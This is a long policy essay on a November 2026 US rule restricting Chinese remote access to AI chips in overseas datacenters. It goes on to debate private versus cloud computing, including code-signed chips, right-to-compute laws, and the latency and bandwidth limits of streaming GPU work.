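On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule that changed this, and it took effect three days later. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. It is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking comments. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law, so it did not need the Remote Access Security Act.

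The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. It regulates the supply of chips to the datacenter. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the more detailed account in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license when four conditions hold together:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips under US export rules, or computers that contain them.
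2. They are going to a datacenter that gives computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
3. The computing power available to such companies exceeds a total of 12,000,000 TPP.
4. The supplier has "knowledge" of all this at the time of the transaction.

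The second condition depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where its engineers work, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The US list of embargoed countries, Country Group D:5, has more than twenty members, including Iran and North Korea, but China is the one with many companies that rent AI chips on this scale.

For the third condition, BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers" as well as within a single site. Linked data centers are sites on a common network that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single whole. Without this rule, an operator could split a customer's chips among three neighboring halls and keep each one under the limit. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would add them together, and to consider whether to separate the computing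 power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for comment.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided learning the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by never asking who a datacenter's customers are. BIS also requires sellers and datacenters to do "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership.

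Suppose a server maker wants to sell 5,000 H100s to a cloud company in Osaka, which has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Beijing. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. If the server maker knows about the agreement, it must apply for a license, and BIS will decide the application on its merits. If the cloud company has only Japanese customers, this part of the rule requires no license.

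Suppose the Osaka company signs the Beijing customer two years after the chips arrive. BIS treats this change of use as a new event that needs a license. The datacenter's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get that license, even if that company had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the requirement, because BIS has removed, for these chips, the exemption that often covers foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

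Datacenters that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that plan to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, and less to those that already have all the chips they want.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. It does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption probably spares companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba a good deal of trouble in their ordinary business. It also means that datacenter operators have to know whether a Chinese customer is using their chips to recommend videos or to train a language model.

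Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting duties, which Stan describes as monthly, but the control on remote access still applies to them. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Malaysia without this license, but it would still need permission to rent large amounts of computing power there to a Chinese developer.

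The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it or add license requirements. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The 12,000,000 limit works like a speed limit and does not cap the total amount of computing. Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the limit equals about 760 H100s:

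12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips total roughly seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 total roughly 45 times the limit.

In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or a little over 9 × 10²⁴ in a year. A company that rents exactly up to the limit would need these times for training runs of different sizes:

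| Size of training run | Time needed at the limit |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval | About 9 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, above which they would ban training | About 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for extra duties | Just over a year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the main threshold in the 2023 US executive order | More than 10 years |

The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model from scratch. A developer that needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the executive order's threshold, would need more than three years. But the limit leaves a lot of room for adapting existing models and training specialized ones. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100, a year's rental at the limit would cost about $37 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

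The limit could be less strict than it looks for two reasons. First, a Chinese developer can combine rented chips with those it has at home, even if it has to run different parts of a project in different places. Second, if algorithms keep improving, the same 760 H100s will train a better model each year, and BIS would have to lower the limit to keep the same effect.

### Reactions to the rule

The delays Chinese developers expect without remote access are the clearest sign that it had weakened the export controls. People familiar with Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, told The Business Times that the company usually releases a major model every six months, but that this could stretch to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing. Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the new restrictions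 could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These estimates come from unnamed people, and companies that hope for licenses have some reason to describe the harm as large. The rule also lets Moonshot rent up to the limit and apply for more. Still, a company that got little of its computing power from abroad would hardly expect its schedule to double. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a similar outlook for Chinese developers and attributes it partly to the new rule and partly to measures by their American competitors.

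Those measures concern distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. The source on GLM-5.5 said that better safeguards against distillation had delayed the model before the chip rule took effect, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later delay comes from the rule. Z.AI has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Developers that lose computing power have a strong reason to look for efficiency gains like this.

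The Business Times reports that some datacenter companies in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That fits a loss of Chinese customers, but rental prices move for many reasons, and a month is a short time. If the rule did cause the drop, it has made computing power cheaper for customers elsewhere.

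China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's 2025 rare earth restrictions give American companies reason to take the warning seriously.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of rules that already required a license to supply chips to Chinese companies abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the agency also makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier datacenter projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Providers that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice believed they were acting lawfully, but some may now have to defend contracts they signed years ago.

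### What the rule does not reach

Datacenters in the United States are the most obvious gap. An export license requirement does not apply to a chip that never leaves the country, and Tan notes that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. He argued in May that closing only the route through third countries would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American datacenters instead. The November rule closes only that route. Supporters of renting might welcome the result, because American agencies can see more at home than in Malaysia. But anyone who wants to deny Chinese developers computing power altogether still needs something like the Remote Access Security Act.

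The rule also depends on knowing who the customer is. Tan notes that shell companies can hide an owner, customers can disguise where they connect from, and a developer can spread its work over several providers. BIS has addressed work spread over several providers only where the datacenters are linked. Two unrelated providers that each rent out a permitted amount may be unable to discover that they serve the same developer unless someone combines their records. Most of the checking falls to the providers, since the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by the controls on physical chips.

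The threshold also applies to work that has nothing to do with AI, because it counts computing power whatever the customer does with it. Recommender systems are the only use that BIS exempts in its summary of the rule. If a Chinese film studio rented a thousand H100s in Japan to render a film, its provider would face the same license requirement as an AI developer's provider. Few studios need that much computing power today, but more harmless customers would approach the limit if ordinary graphics work moved from local GPUs into datacenters, as advocates of cloud computing propose. Tan suggests limiting controls to chips more powerful than streaming, storage and other regular services need. That would help an office that streams its desktops, but not a customer who needs the fastest chips for scientific simulations.

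Developers can also get around chip controls through distillation, which means sending questions to an American company's model and training their own model on the answers. This doesn't require renting chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that China's growing use of distillation could make the chip restrictions less effective. Developers still need chips to train their own models, but fewer than they would need to reach the same ability without distillation. So far, the defense against distillation has come mainly from American AI companies.

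The rule also does little to restrict datacenters that do not use American technology. US export law covers many chips made abroad, because their makers rely on American designs or equipment, and the tighter checks on chip factories should make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in other countries. The law is much less effective against chips that China designs and makes itself. This gap is small for now, since Tan reports that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. But the Chinese government has been pushing its technology companies to use Chinese chips, and the new rule gives datacenters in Southeast Asia a reason to consider them too. A datacenter that switched could rent to anyone without US approval, though it would lose access to the best hardware.

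## The case for leaving powerful hardware in private hands

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander assured readers that chip rules would not affect their phones and laptops. Some replied that they had never worried about phones and laptops. One had built a desktop in 2016 from old server parts, which cost less than equally powerful new parts. This reader expected to keep buying old datacenter hardware as it got cheaper, and feared having to register such a machine or finding restrictions built into the next one. Another thought that individuals would end up owning just enough hardware to connect to somebody else's.

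People who take this position object to a world in which individuals have only a screen and a cloud account. They mostly don't object to inspectors in large datacenters, and the owner of the home-built machine would accept rules for hardware too powerful to run at home, as long as the limit rose with the technology. Plan A would not deprive individuals of powerful hardware, since it leaves graphics cards alone for now. Cloud computing could, even without a law, if so many designers and gamers switched to remote services that chipmakers stopped selling powerful cards to the public.

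### What a provider can see, refuse and end

Photo-editing software on a home GPU works without an internet connection, and nobody else learns what is in the pictures. If the same software runs on a cloud provider's server, the provider can keep copies, reject some pictures, raise the price or close the account. Police normally have to turn up with a warrant to search a home computer, so the owner finds out. When they search a cloud account, the provider receives the order, and in the United States a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer.

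Providers already look at what some customers do. Alexander recounts that OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account over posts about gun violence months before its owner killed eight people in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander argues that people who call chip registration dystopian already live with this kind of monitoring. Defenders of private hardware can answer that this is a reason to own a machine, since nobody reviews a conversation with an open-weight model on a home GPU. But the same case shows why many people want such conversations reviewed. Plan A itself calls for consumer AI services to retain no user data.

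Governments can also shut down a service outright. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on July 1. Alexander writes that the government feared people would use Anthropic's Claude Fable for hacking and terrorism, and let it return once the company promised more safeguards. Customers who relied on the withdrawn models lost access to them for nineteen days, even if their work was harmless.

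This is good evidence that a government can force the withdrawal of a hosted model, but weaker evidence about hardware. Anyone who rented raw computing capacity kept it. The owner of a powerful home workstation couldn't have run Claude Fable either, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. They could only have run a less capable open-weight model, though nobody could have withdrawn it. The November 2026 rule on remote access is more relevant because it directly threatens rentals of raw computing capacity.

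Heim and Egan value a cloud provider's power to cut off a foreign company that rents AI chips, but the provider could just as easily cut off an architect or a journalist who has no local machine. Confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work even while the chip is processing it, could stop the provider from reading the work, but the provider could still switch off the machine.

### Control in a few hands

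Large datacenters are easy to inspect partly because a few companies own them. That concentration also lets a government control a great deal of computing by pressuring those companies, and it gives the companies power over everyone who depends on them. Researchers who favor governing compute acknowledge this risk. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research center that contributed to Sastry and colleagues' paper, says in its announcement that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power.

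Plan A tries to spread control among many companies and countries. It would ban new open-weight models but require AI companies to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough computing power could build something comparable. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their research. He also says that foreign companies always comply when the US government tells them to block American users, so a wide choice of providers abroad might not help an American much.

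His main reply is that power will concentrate even more without a plan, since the company that wins the AI race could end up with the income that now goes to the world's workers. Private GPUs would do little to prevent that. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's TPP. A million of them would, on paper, provide less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, and their owners could not link them into anything like a datacenter. A home machine is more useful as a fallback, because its owner can keep working after a provider closes their account, though this does not reduce the provider's power over anyone else.

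### Experiment without permission

Someone who owns a computer can try things that a cautious company would not allow. In *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, the security engineer Alec Muffett expects governments to cap the computing power people may have at home, and to register and tax anyone who exceeds the cap. He sees this as part of a broader trend towards banning things on a computer that are legal with pencil and paper, and implies that good things have come from people hacking in their garages.

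A reader of Muffett's post recalls a supercomputer that the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra built in Lausanne out of PlayStation 3 consoles. In 2008 Lenstra and several colleagues used about 200 of the consoles to forge the kind of certificate that web browsers use to recognize genuine sites. They wanted to prove that a common way of signing certificates was unsafe, and the companies that still used it soon stopped. A cloud provider that watches for attacks might well have blocked an unknown customer who tried the same thing.

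Muffett also argues that limits on scale mostly stop amateurs. A messaging service can slow spam by letting people forward an attachment to only five others at a time, but committed spammers get around the limit. The comparison is weak for the largest AI models, because spam is cheap and a leading training run costs at least tens of millions of dollars, however clever the developer. It is stronger for small models, which people can train or adapt on modest hardware.

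People can do plenty of experimenting on rented hardware too. A student who can't afford a $2,000 graphics card can rent a faster chip for a few dollars an hour, usually without explaining what they will use it for. Renters would lose that freedom if providers had to ask, and several proposals for overseeing datacenters would require providers to ask their largest customers.

Alexander's readers also argued about what people might do in private with a capable model. One feared that it could help somebody build a bomb within hours of an upsetting event, before they calmed down. Another replied that this might happen once or twice, but not often enough to justify worldwide precautions. Neither gave figures, and the answer depends heavily on how capable the models become.

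### Limits that ordinary computers outgrow

A limit that affects only datacenters today may affect home computers later. If computing keeps getting cheaper at Alexander's rate of 30% a year, an H100's worth, now $40,000 by his figure, will cost about $1,100 in ten years. The sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities cost $640,000 today, and in fifteen years the same computing power would cost:

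$640,000 × 0.7¹⁵ ≈ $3,000

An engineer's workstation could then exceed a limit that its authors wrote with AI companies in mind.

After the United States restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just under the limits. The government rewrote the limits in October 2023, and the new TPP threshold of 4,800 also covered the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then made a slower version of the card for Chinese gamers. One of Alexander's readers predicted that domestic rules would follow the same pattern. Chipmakers would design products just below the line, those products would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would widen the rules until they covered nearly every computer. So far this has happened only with export rules, and nobody in the United States needs permission to buy the card.

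The usual reply is that regulators can change the threshold for controlled hardware. Sastry and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing which technologies to control, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. US export limits have changed in this way before. In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under the export rules, and a higher limit took effect within months.

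Whether a limit can rise depends on its purpose. US export controls are meant to keep China behind, so the government can relax them as the best American chips improve. A limit based on how much computing power is enough to train a dangerous model can't rise just because the chips on the market improve, and it has to fall if better algorithms let people train the same model with less. This kind of limit threatens owners of home workstations most, and regular review doesn't help them.

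Alexander answers that the problem may never arise. Plan A would restrict consumer hardware only if its total computing power were on course to double. That total grows much more slowly than the computing power of AI chips, and at current rates it would not double until the mid-2030s. This is more reassuring about buying a graphics card next year than about owning a powerful machine in 2040.

### Chips that run only approved code

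The possible redesign of consumer chips alarmed some readers more than a tax would. Several asked how a chip could perform the arithmetic for graphics but block it for AI, when both consist largely of multiplying matrices. Others replied that AI chips and graphics chips already differ in measurable ways, and that legal distinctions are often arbitrary.

Nvidia tried this kind of restriction in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Nvidia soon mistakenly published a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had bypassed it entirely. Separating AI from graphics would be harder, because many games now use small AI models to sharpen the picture. The idea still appeals to people who worry about open-weight models. *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level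 of GPUs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests GPUs that would not load some of these models.

Code signing is a more general method. An approved authority uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to a program. The chip holds a matching public key, which lets it check the signature but not create one. The chip does not run the program if the signature is missing or if anyone has changed the program since the authority signed it.

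In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended code signing there in a discussion of whether the world could permanently prevent superintelligence. The opening post argued that datacenter bans would buy time, but that lasting prevention would need measures far more invasive than the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites, because people could probably, in principle, train a superintelligence on a laptop. Habryka disagreed because he thought governments could stop progress in chips and algorithms long before laptops became that dangerous. They could use the time to develop hardware that protects its users' privacy but won't run dangerous code. He proposed that high-performance chips should run only signed code, as one measure no more invasive than nuclear inspection.

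Nick Tarleton replied that controlling what runs on widely used hardware seemed drastically more invasive, though he might not say the same of a rule covering only the largest supercomputers. Habryka then specified AI chips that cost more than about $1,000, and said he didn't see how this would meaningfully change anyone's life. He pointed out that iPhones and Android phones run only signed code, as do game consoles, where he said most gaming takes place.

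Tarleton had called the rule invasive because it would limit far more people than the reactor operators and uranium handlers subject to nuclear inspection. But he conceded that if unrestricted general-purpose processors remained on sale, little would change in practice and people would keep the important freedoms. He could also see why somebody might call the rule no more invasive than nuclear inspection, since only a few chipmakers would have to comply. He still thought it mattered that no law requires phones and consoles to be locked, and mattered more that people can easily buy unrestricted machines instead.

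Habryka's comparison is weaker than it looks. Android has long let users install programs signed with developers' own keys, so a signature there shows who wrote a program, not that anyone approved it. People also play a great many games on ordinary PCs. And the owner of a locked console can lose features it came with. The PlayStation 3 originally let owners install another operating system, which made Lenstra's supercomputer possible, but Sony removed that option with a software update in 2010.

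A rule for "AI chips" above $1,000 would also affect home users unless it excluded gaming cards, since Nvidia's best one now lists at about $2,000. The authority would have to decide whether to sign general tools. If it signed a standard library for matrix multiplication, users could train any model with it, and if it refused, scientists and programmers could no longer write their own software for the chip. Habryka admitted elsewhere in the discussion that signing would be fairly annoying for people who run large clusters, but he expected little economic harm outside AI.

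### Right-to-compute laws

Some American politicians want to give private computing legal protection, and in April 2025 Montana became the first state to do so. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the state restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, based the law on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. He says "Computation is speech" in a Montana Senate Republicans press release, Schmauch's *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*.

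The law clearly covers personal machines, since it defines computational resources to include hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that processes information. If Montana required residents to register any computer above a certain speed, a resident could challenge the rule, and the state would have to show that no milder measure would work. According to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, the main benefit is that the government has to justify restricting a technology, so citizens no longer have to persuade an agency that it is lawful.

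But Montana's right-to-compute law does little about the dangers that defenders of private hardware describe. It binds only state and local government, and by its own terms does not override federal law. It would not have helped a customer in Montana who lost access to Claude Fable in June 2026, and it could not stop Congress from adopting a system like Plan A's. It also leaves cloud providers free to refuse customers. And because it protects only lawful purposes, a later legislature could perhaps get around it by outlawing a particular use of a computer. Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, criticizes its vague rules and lack of penalties.

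The law protects the owner of a large datacenter just as it protects the owner of a gaming computer, although it expressly lets the state act against nuisances that datacenters cause. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* argues that such laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI, and notes that they arrived at a convenient time for large corporations, which were racing to build datacenters. The American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members include state legislators and companies, promotes a model version, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). A law that speeds up datacenter construction could even strengthen the cloud companies that people would then depend on.

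Other states have been slower to follow. Gizmodo lists bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one that failed in Idaho. New Hampshire's bill would base the right on privacy as well as property and free expression, which brings it closer to the case for local machines. The legislature's record, *relative to the right to compute* (New Hampshire General Court, 2026), shows that a House committee backed the bill 15 to 0 and the House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to a committee for further study in May.

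### Exempting small-scale computing

The main researchers on compute governance want to leave home computers alone, so the dispute over these machines is narrower than the arguments about dystopia suggest. The first of the five principles in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary is to exclude small-scale AI computing, such as the GPU in a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster, and all non-AI computing. The other principles are to use methods that protect privacy, to keep compute controls for cases that justify acting before any harm occurs, to review the list of controlled technologies regularly, and to give the people affected legal and procedural safeguards.

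Most owners of home workstations could accept these principles, which address the fear of registration and reduce the fear of a fixed limit. But the principles don't reduce dependence on cloud providers, because people can lose access to powerful local machines through prices and product decisions as well as law.

The exemption also depends on the judgment that small computers can't do much harm, and some of the people who most want to stop superintelligence doubt that this will remain true. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures against superintelligence "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, which introduces an interview with Lennart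 Heim, describes a similar worry that once a home computer is enough, tracking every dangerous collection of chips would be impractical and invasive.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research into more efficient AI algorithms. Habryka would suppress some of this research too, and thinks it would be enough to stop large-scale investment and the publication of important advances. Such limits would keep home computers free of controls for longer, but they would restrict what scientists may study and publish. Defenders of private computing, who often call computation a form of speech, would find those restrictions hard to accept.

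## Can remote services replace local GPUs?

Moving graphics work into datacenters would help governments restrict local chips only if the datacenter took over the calculations that now need a powerful GPU. Much of what people call cloud software leaves those calculations on the user's computer. For example, a browser may download a program and run it locally, using the computer's own GPU.

### Where each program does its calculations

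Photopea is a free photo editor that looks much like Adobe Photoshop and opens as a web page. Its product page, *Free Online Photo Editor*, describes it as "fully local": it uses the visitor's own processor and GPU and runs better on better hardware. Its developer, Ivan Kutskir, told Reddit users that they could load the page, disconnect from the internet and keep editing (Scott, 2019). Someone who switches from an installed photo editor to Photopea still needs roughly the same GPU.

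Adobe's web version of Photoshop also does most of its work on the user's device. Photoshop is a very large program written in C++, which browsers can't run directly. According to Bram.us' *Adobe Photoshop in the browser thanks to WASM/Emscripten* (2021), Adobe used a tool called Emscripten to convert the code into WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers run at close to the speed of an installed program. web.dev's *Photoshop's journey to the web* explains that Photoshop files can be too big for the computer's memory, so the browser keeps part of the picture on the local disk and fetches it as the user moves around the picture.

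Some of Photoshop's AI features have moved from the datacenter to the user's computer. In October 2021 an Adobe employee wrote on the company's forum that Select Subject, which outlines the main figure in a photo, used the cloud in the web version (Adobe, 2021). By 2023 Adobe was running a similar tool, Object Selection, in the browser with Google's machine-learning library, to avoid network delay, according to the library's blog (TensorFlow, 2023).

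Tools that generate pictures mostly run on servers. If a Photoshop user selects an empty patch of lawn and asks for a dog, the program sends the request and the surrounding part of the picture to Adobe, where an AI model generates the dog. The best models of this kind need more memory than most home computers have, and users will wait several seconds for a picture.

Onshape, a computer-aided design (CAD) program for engineers, divides the work between its servers and the user's GPU. The servers store the exact shape of each part and use the Parasolid geometry library to recalculate it when an engineer widens a hole. According to Onshape, the browser receives triangles that approximate the part's surface, rather than finished images or the exact geometry. The user's GPU draws these triangles, so the engineer can rotate the part without waiting for the server.

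According to Onshape's help pages, drawing those triangles is most of the work that the user's computer does. They recommend a dedicated graphics card for large assemblies, though a cheap gaming card is enough. Onshape's servers mainly do the work that an installed CAD program would give to the computer's central processor, while the GPU's work stays on the user's computer. Anyone who wants fewer GPUs in private hands would want the GPU's work moved instead. Zoo's *The KittyCAD Geometry Engine* describes such a design, in which the server draws the model and streams live video, so users don't need an expensive card.

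GeForce NOW, Nvidia's cloud gaming service, and streamed workstations do everything remotely except decode and display the video. Final rendering for films and architecture can also move to a datacenter, and it suits one better than games do because nobody is waiting for the next frame. If an animation has 1,000 frames and each takes a GPU one hour, one GPU in the studio needs about six weeks, while a hundred rented GPUs finish in ten hours, and the studio pays for the same 1,000 GPU-hours either way.

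| Program | What the datacenter does | What the user's GPU does | Can customers run their own code in the datacenter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photopea | Delivers the program | All the graphics work | No |
| Photoshop on the web | Generates images, stores files | Most other graphics work | No |
| Onshape | Calculates exact geometry | Draws the model | Only scripts in Onshape's own language |
| GeForce NOW | Runs the whole game | Decodes video | No, only games from a catalogue |
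| Streamed workstation | Runs everything | Decodes video | Yes, usually |

### Delay

At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds. When a game runs on a home computer, it calculates the result of a mouse click and shows it a few frames later. With a streaming service, the click also has to travel to the datacenter, and the server has to compress the finished frame and send it back to the player's device, which decompresses it.

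Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a datacenter 1,000 kilometers away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every round trip, and more in practice because cables don't run in a straight line. NVIDIA's *System Requirements* sets a limit of 80 milliseconds of network delay for GeForce NOW and recommends less than 40. At 60 frames a second, 80 milliseconds is almost five frames, and 40 is about two and a half.

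The network is only part of the delay. In 2013 Ryan Shea and colleagues found that a game took about 167 milliseconds to respond to a command on OnLive, an early streaming service, compared with about 37 milliseconds for the same game on a local computer. Services have improved since then, but in 2021 Hassan Iqbal and colleagues tested Google Stadia, Amazon Luna and GeForce NOW and found that processing in the datacenter caused up to 74% of the delay players experienced. Building datacenters closer to players would not remove this processing delay.

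In a 2014 study, Mark Claypool and David Finkel added delay to the connection while volunteers played streamed games. Scores fell steadily, by up to 25% for each extra 100 milliseconds, even though the games were of kinds that usually tolerate delay well. The study is old, but faster servers don't change how people react to a given delay. If the same relation holds for shorter delays, Nvidia's recommended maximum of 40 milliseconds would lower a player's score by up to 10%, and the 80-millisecond limit would lower it by up to 20%. Such delays matter a great deal in a competitive shooting game but hardly at all in chess.

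Creative work also varies in how much delay it can tolerate. If streaming adds 80 milliseconds, an illustrator moving a pen at half a meter per second sees the line trail four centimeters further behind the tip. An architect who changes a wall and waits for the building to redraw will barely notice the added delay.

### Bandwidth and color

A full high-definition picture has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and a computer normally uses 24 bits for the color of each one. Without compression, 60 such pictures a second would need:

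1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 60 ≈ 3 billion bits per second

That is about three times what a fast home connection carries. For GeForce NOW, NVIDIA asks for 25 million bits per second (25 Mbps) at this picture size and frame rate, so the service compresses the video about 120 times. For the larger 4K format at 120 frames a second, NVIDIA asks for 45 Mbps, while the uncompressed video would need 24 billion bits per second, so the service compresses it more than 500 times.

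Streaming a game as video, even compressed, uses far more data than an ordinary online game, which only exchanges the players' moves and positions. *Network Anatomy and Real-Time Measurement of Nvidia GeForce NOW Cloud Gaming* (Lyu, Madanapalli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 to 0.2 Mbps for a typical console game and 10 to 20 Mbps or more for a cloud game. At 25 Mbps, an hour of streaming uses about 11 gigabytes, so 100 hours a month uses more than a terabyte.

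Lyu and colleagues also recorded 362 hours of GeForce NOW play over a month on an Australian university's network, which also serves student housing. Browsers accounted for about 36% of the playing time, all of it at low resolution. The researchers suspect that Nvidia has optimized the browser version less than the app. The laptop app accounted for 51% of the time and mostly showed high definition, but it often fell from 60 to 30 frames a second, probably to keep the picture sharp. These students apparently found the service good enough to use, but many of them got a worse picture than a decent local GPU would have given them.

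Compression is a bigger problem for people who work with color. Most streaming video stores the brightness of every pixel but only one color value for each block of four, because eyes are less sensitive to color detail. Few players notice the missing detail, but a photographer preparing a print catalogue may not be able to tell whether a faint tint around a sleeve is in the picture or comes from the compression. Software for remote workstations can often send full color, but this uses more bandwidth, and the photographer still needs a calibrated monitor at home.

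### Offline work, private files and slow connections

People without a reliable connection, such as a photographer on a plane or an engineer on a remote building site, can't use a remote service however good the video is. Photopea keeps working without a connection once it has loaded, unlike GeForce NOW.

Others may not be free to upload their files. A hospital has to protect its patients' scans, and a studio's contract may forbid it to send an unreleased film to outside servers. Photopea's *Terms Of Use* state that files never leave the user's device, which makes the program usable for this work when a remote service may not be. Large studios do use cloud providers, after security reviews that a freelance designer couldn't easily arrange. Some users also object to depending on any provider.

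*Cloud Gaming Removes Barriers to Playing Games but Creates New Ones* (Scarr, 2026) says that cloud gaming removes the cost of hardware but brings other barriers, including internet costs, connection speeds and regional limits. GeForce NOW requires at least 15 Mbps, even at 720p. Somebody with a 10 Mbps line can't use it, but can download a 100-gigabyte game in about 22 hours and then play it on a local GPU for years. A restriction on local GPUs would hurt people with slow connections most, and they often live far from datacenters too.

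### How many GPUs a shared service needs

A gaming card at home is idle most of the day. A datacenter can give the same GPU to one customer in the afternoon and another in the evening, so it needs fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 people each own a gaming card and 15% of them are playing at the busiest time of the week. A streaming service for those people needs:

1,000 × 0.15 = 150 GPUs

That is a reduction of 85%. The service also needs some spare GPUs. If all 1,000 people decided independently when to play, the number playing at once would rarely exceed about 185. But a popular new game or a snow day might lead 300 of them to play at the same time, and the service would then need 300 GPUs or a queue.

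Latency limits how far services can share GPUs across time zones. GPUs that sit idle during the European night can't serve players in California, because the round trip takes roughly 150 milliseconds, nearly twice Nvidia's limit. Jon Scarr, who writes about cloud gaming for the site Cloud Dosage, explains in *Why More GPUs Don't Always Mean More Cloud Gaming Capacity* (2026) that a new GPU does not automatically make room for one more player. Each game also needs processor time and memory, and the service has to find a server with the right combination free.

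The 150 GPUs would still be idle much of the time. If each of the 1,000 customers plays ten hours a week, an average of about 60 GPUs are busy:

1,000 × 10 ÷ 168 ≈ 60

The owner has a reason to rent out the other 90 to companies with AI work. Only players who live nearby want them, and mainly in the evening, but those companies can use them at any hour and from another continent.

### Graphics card prices in 2026

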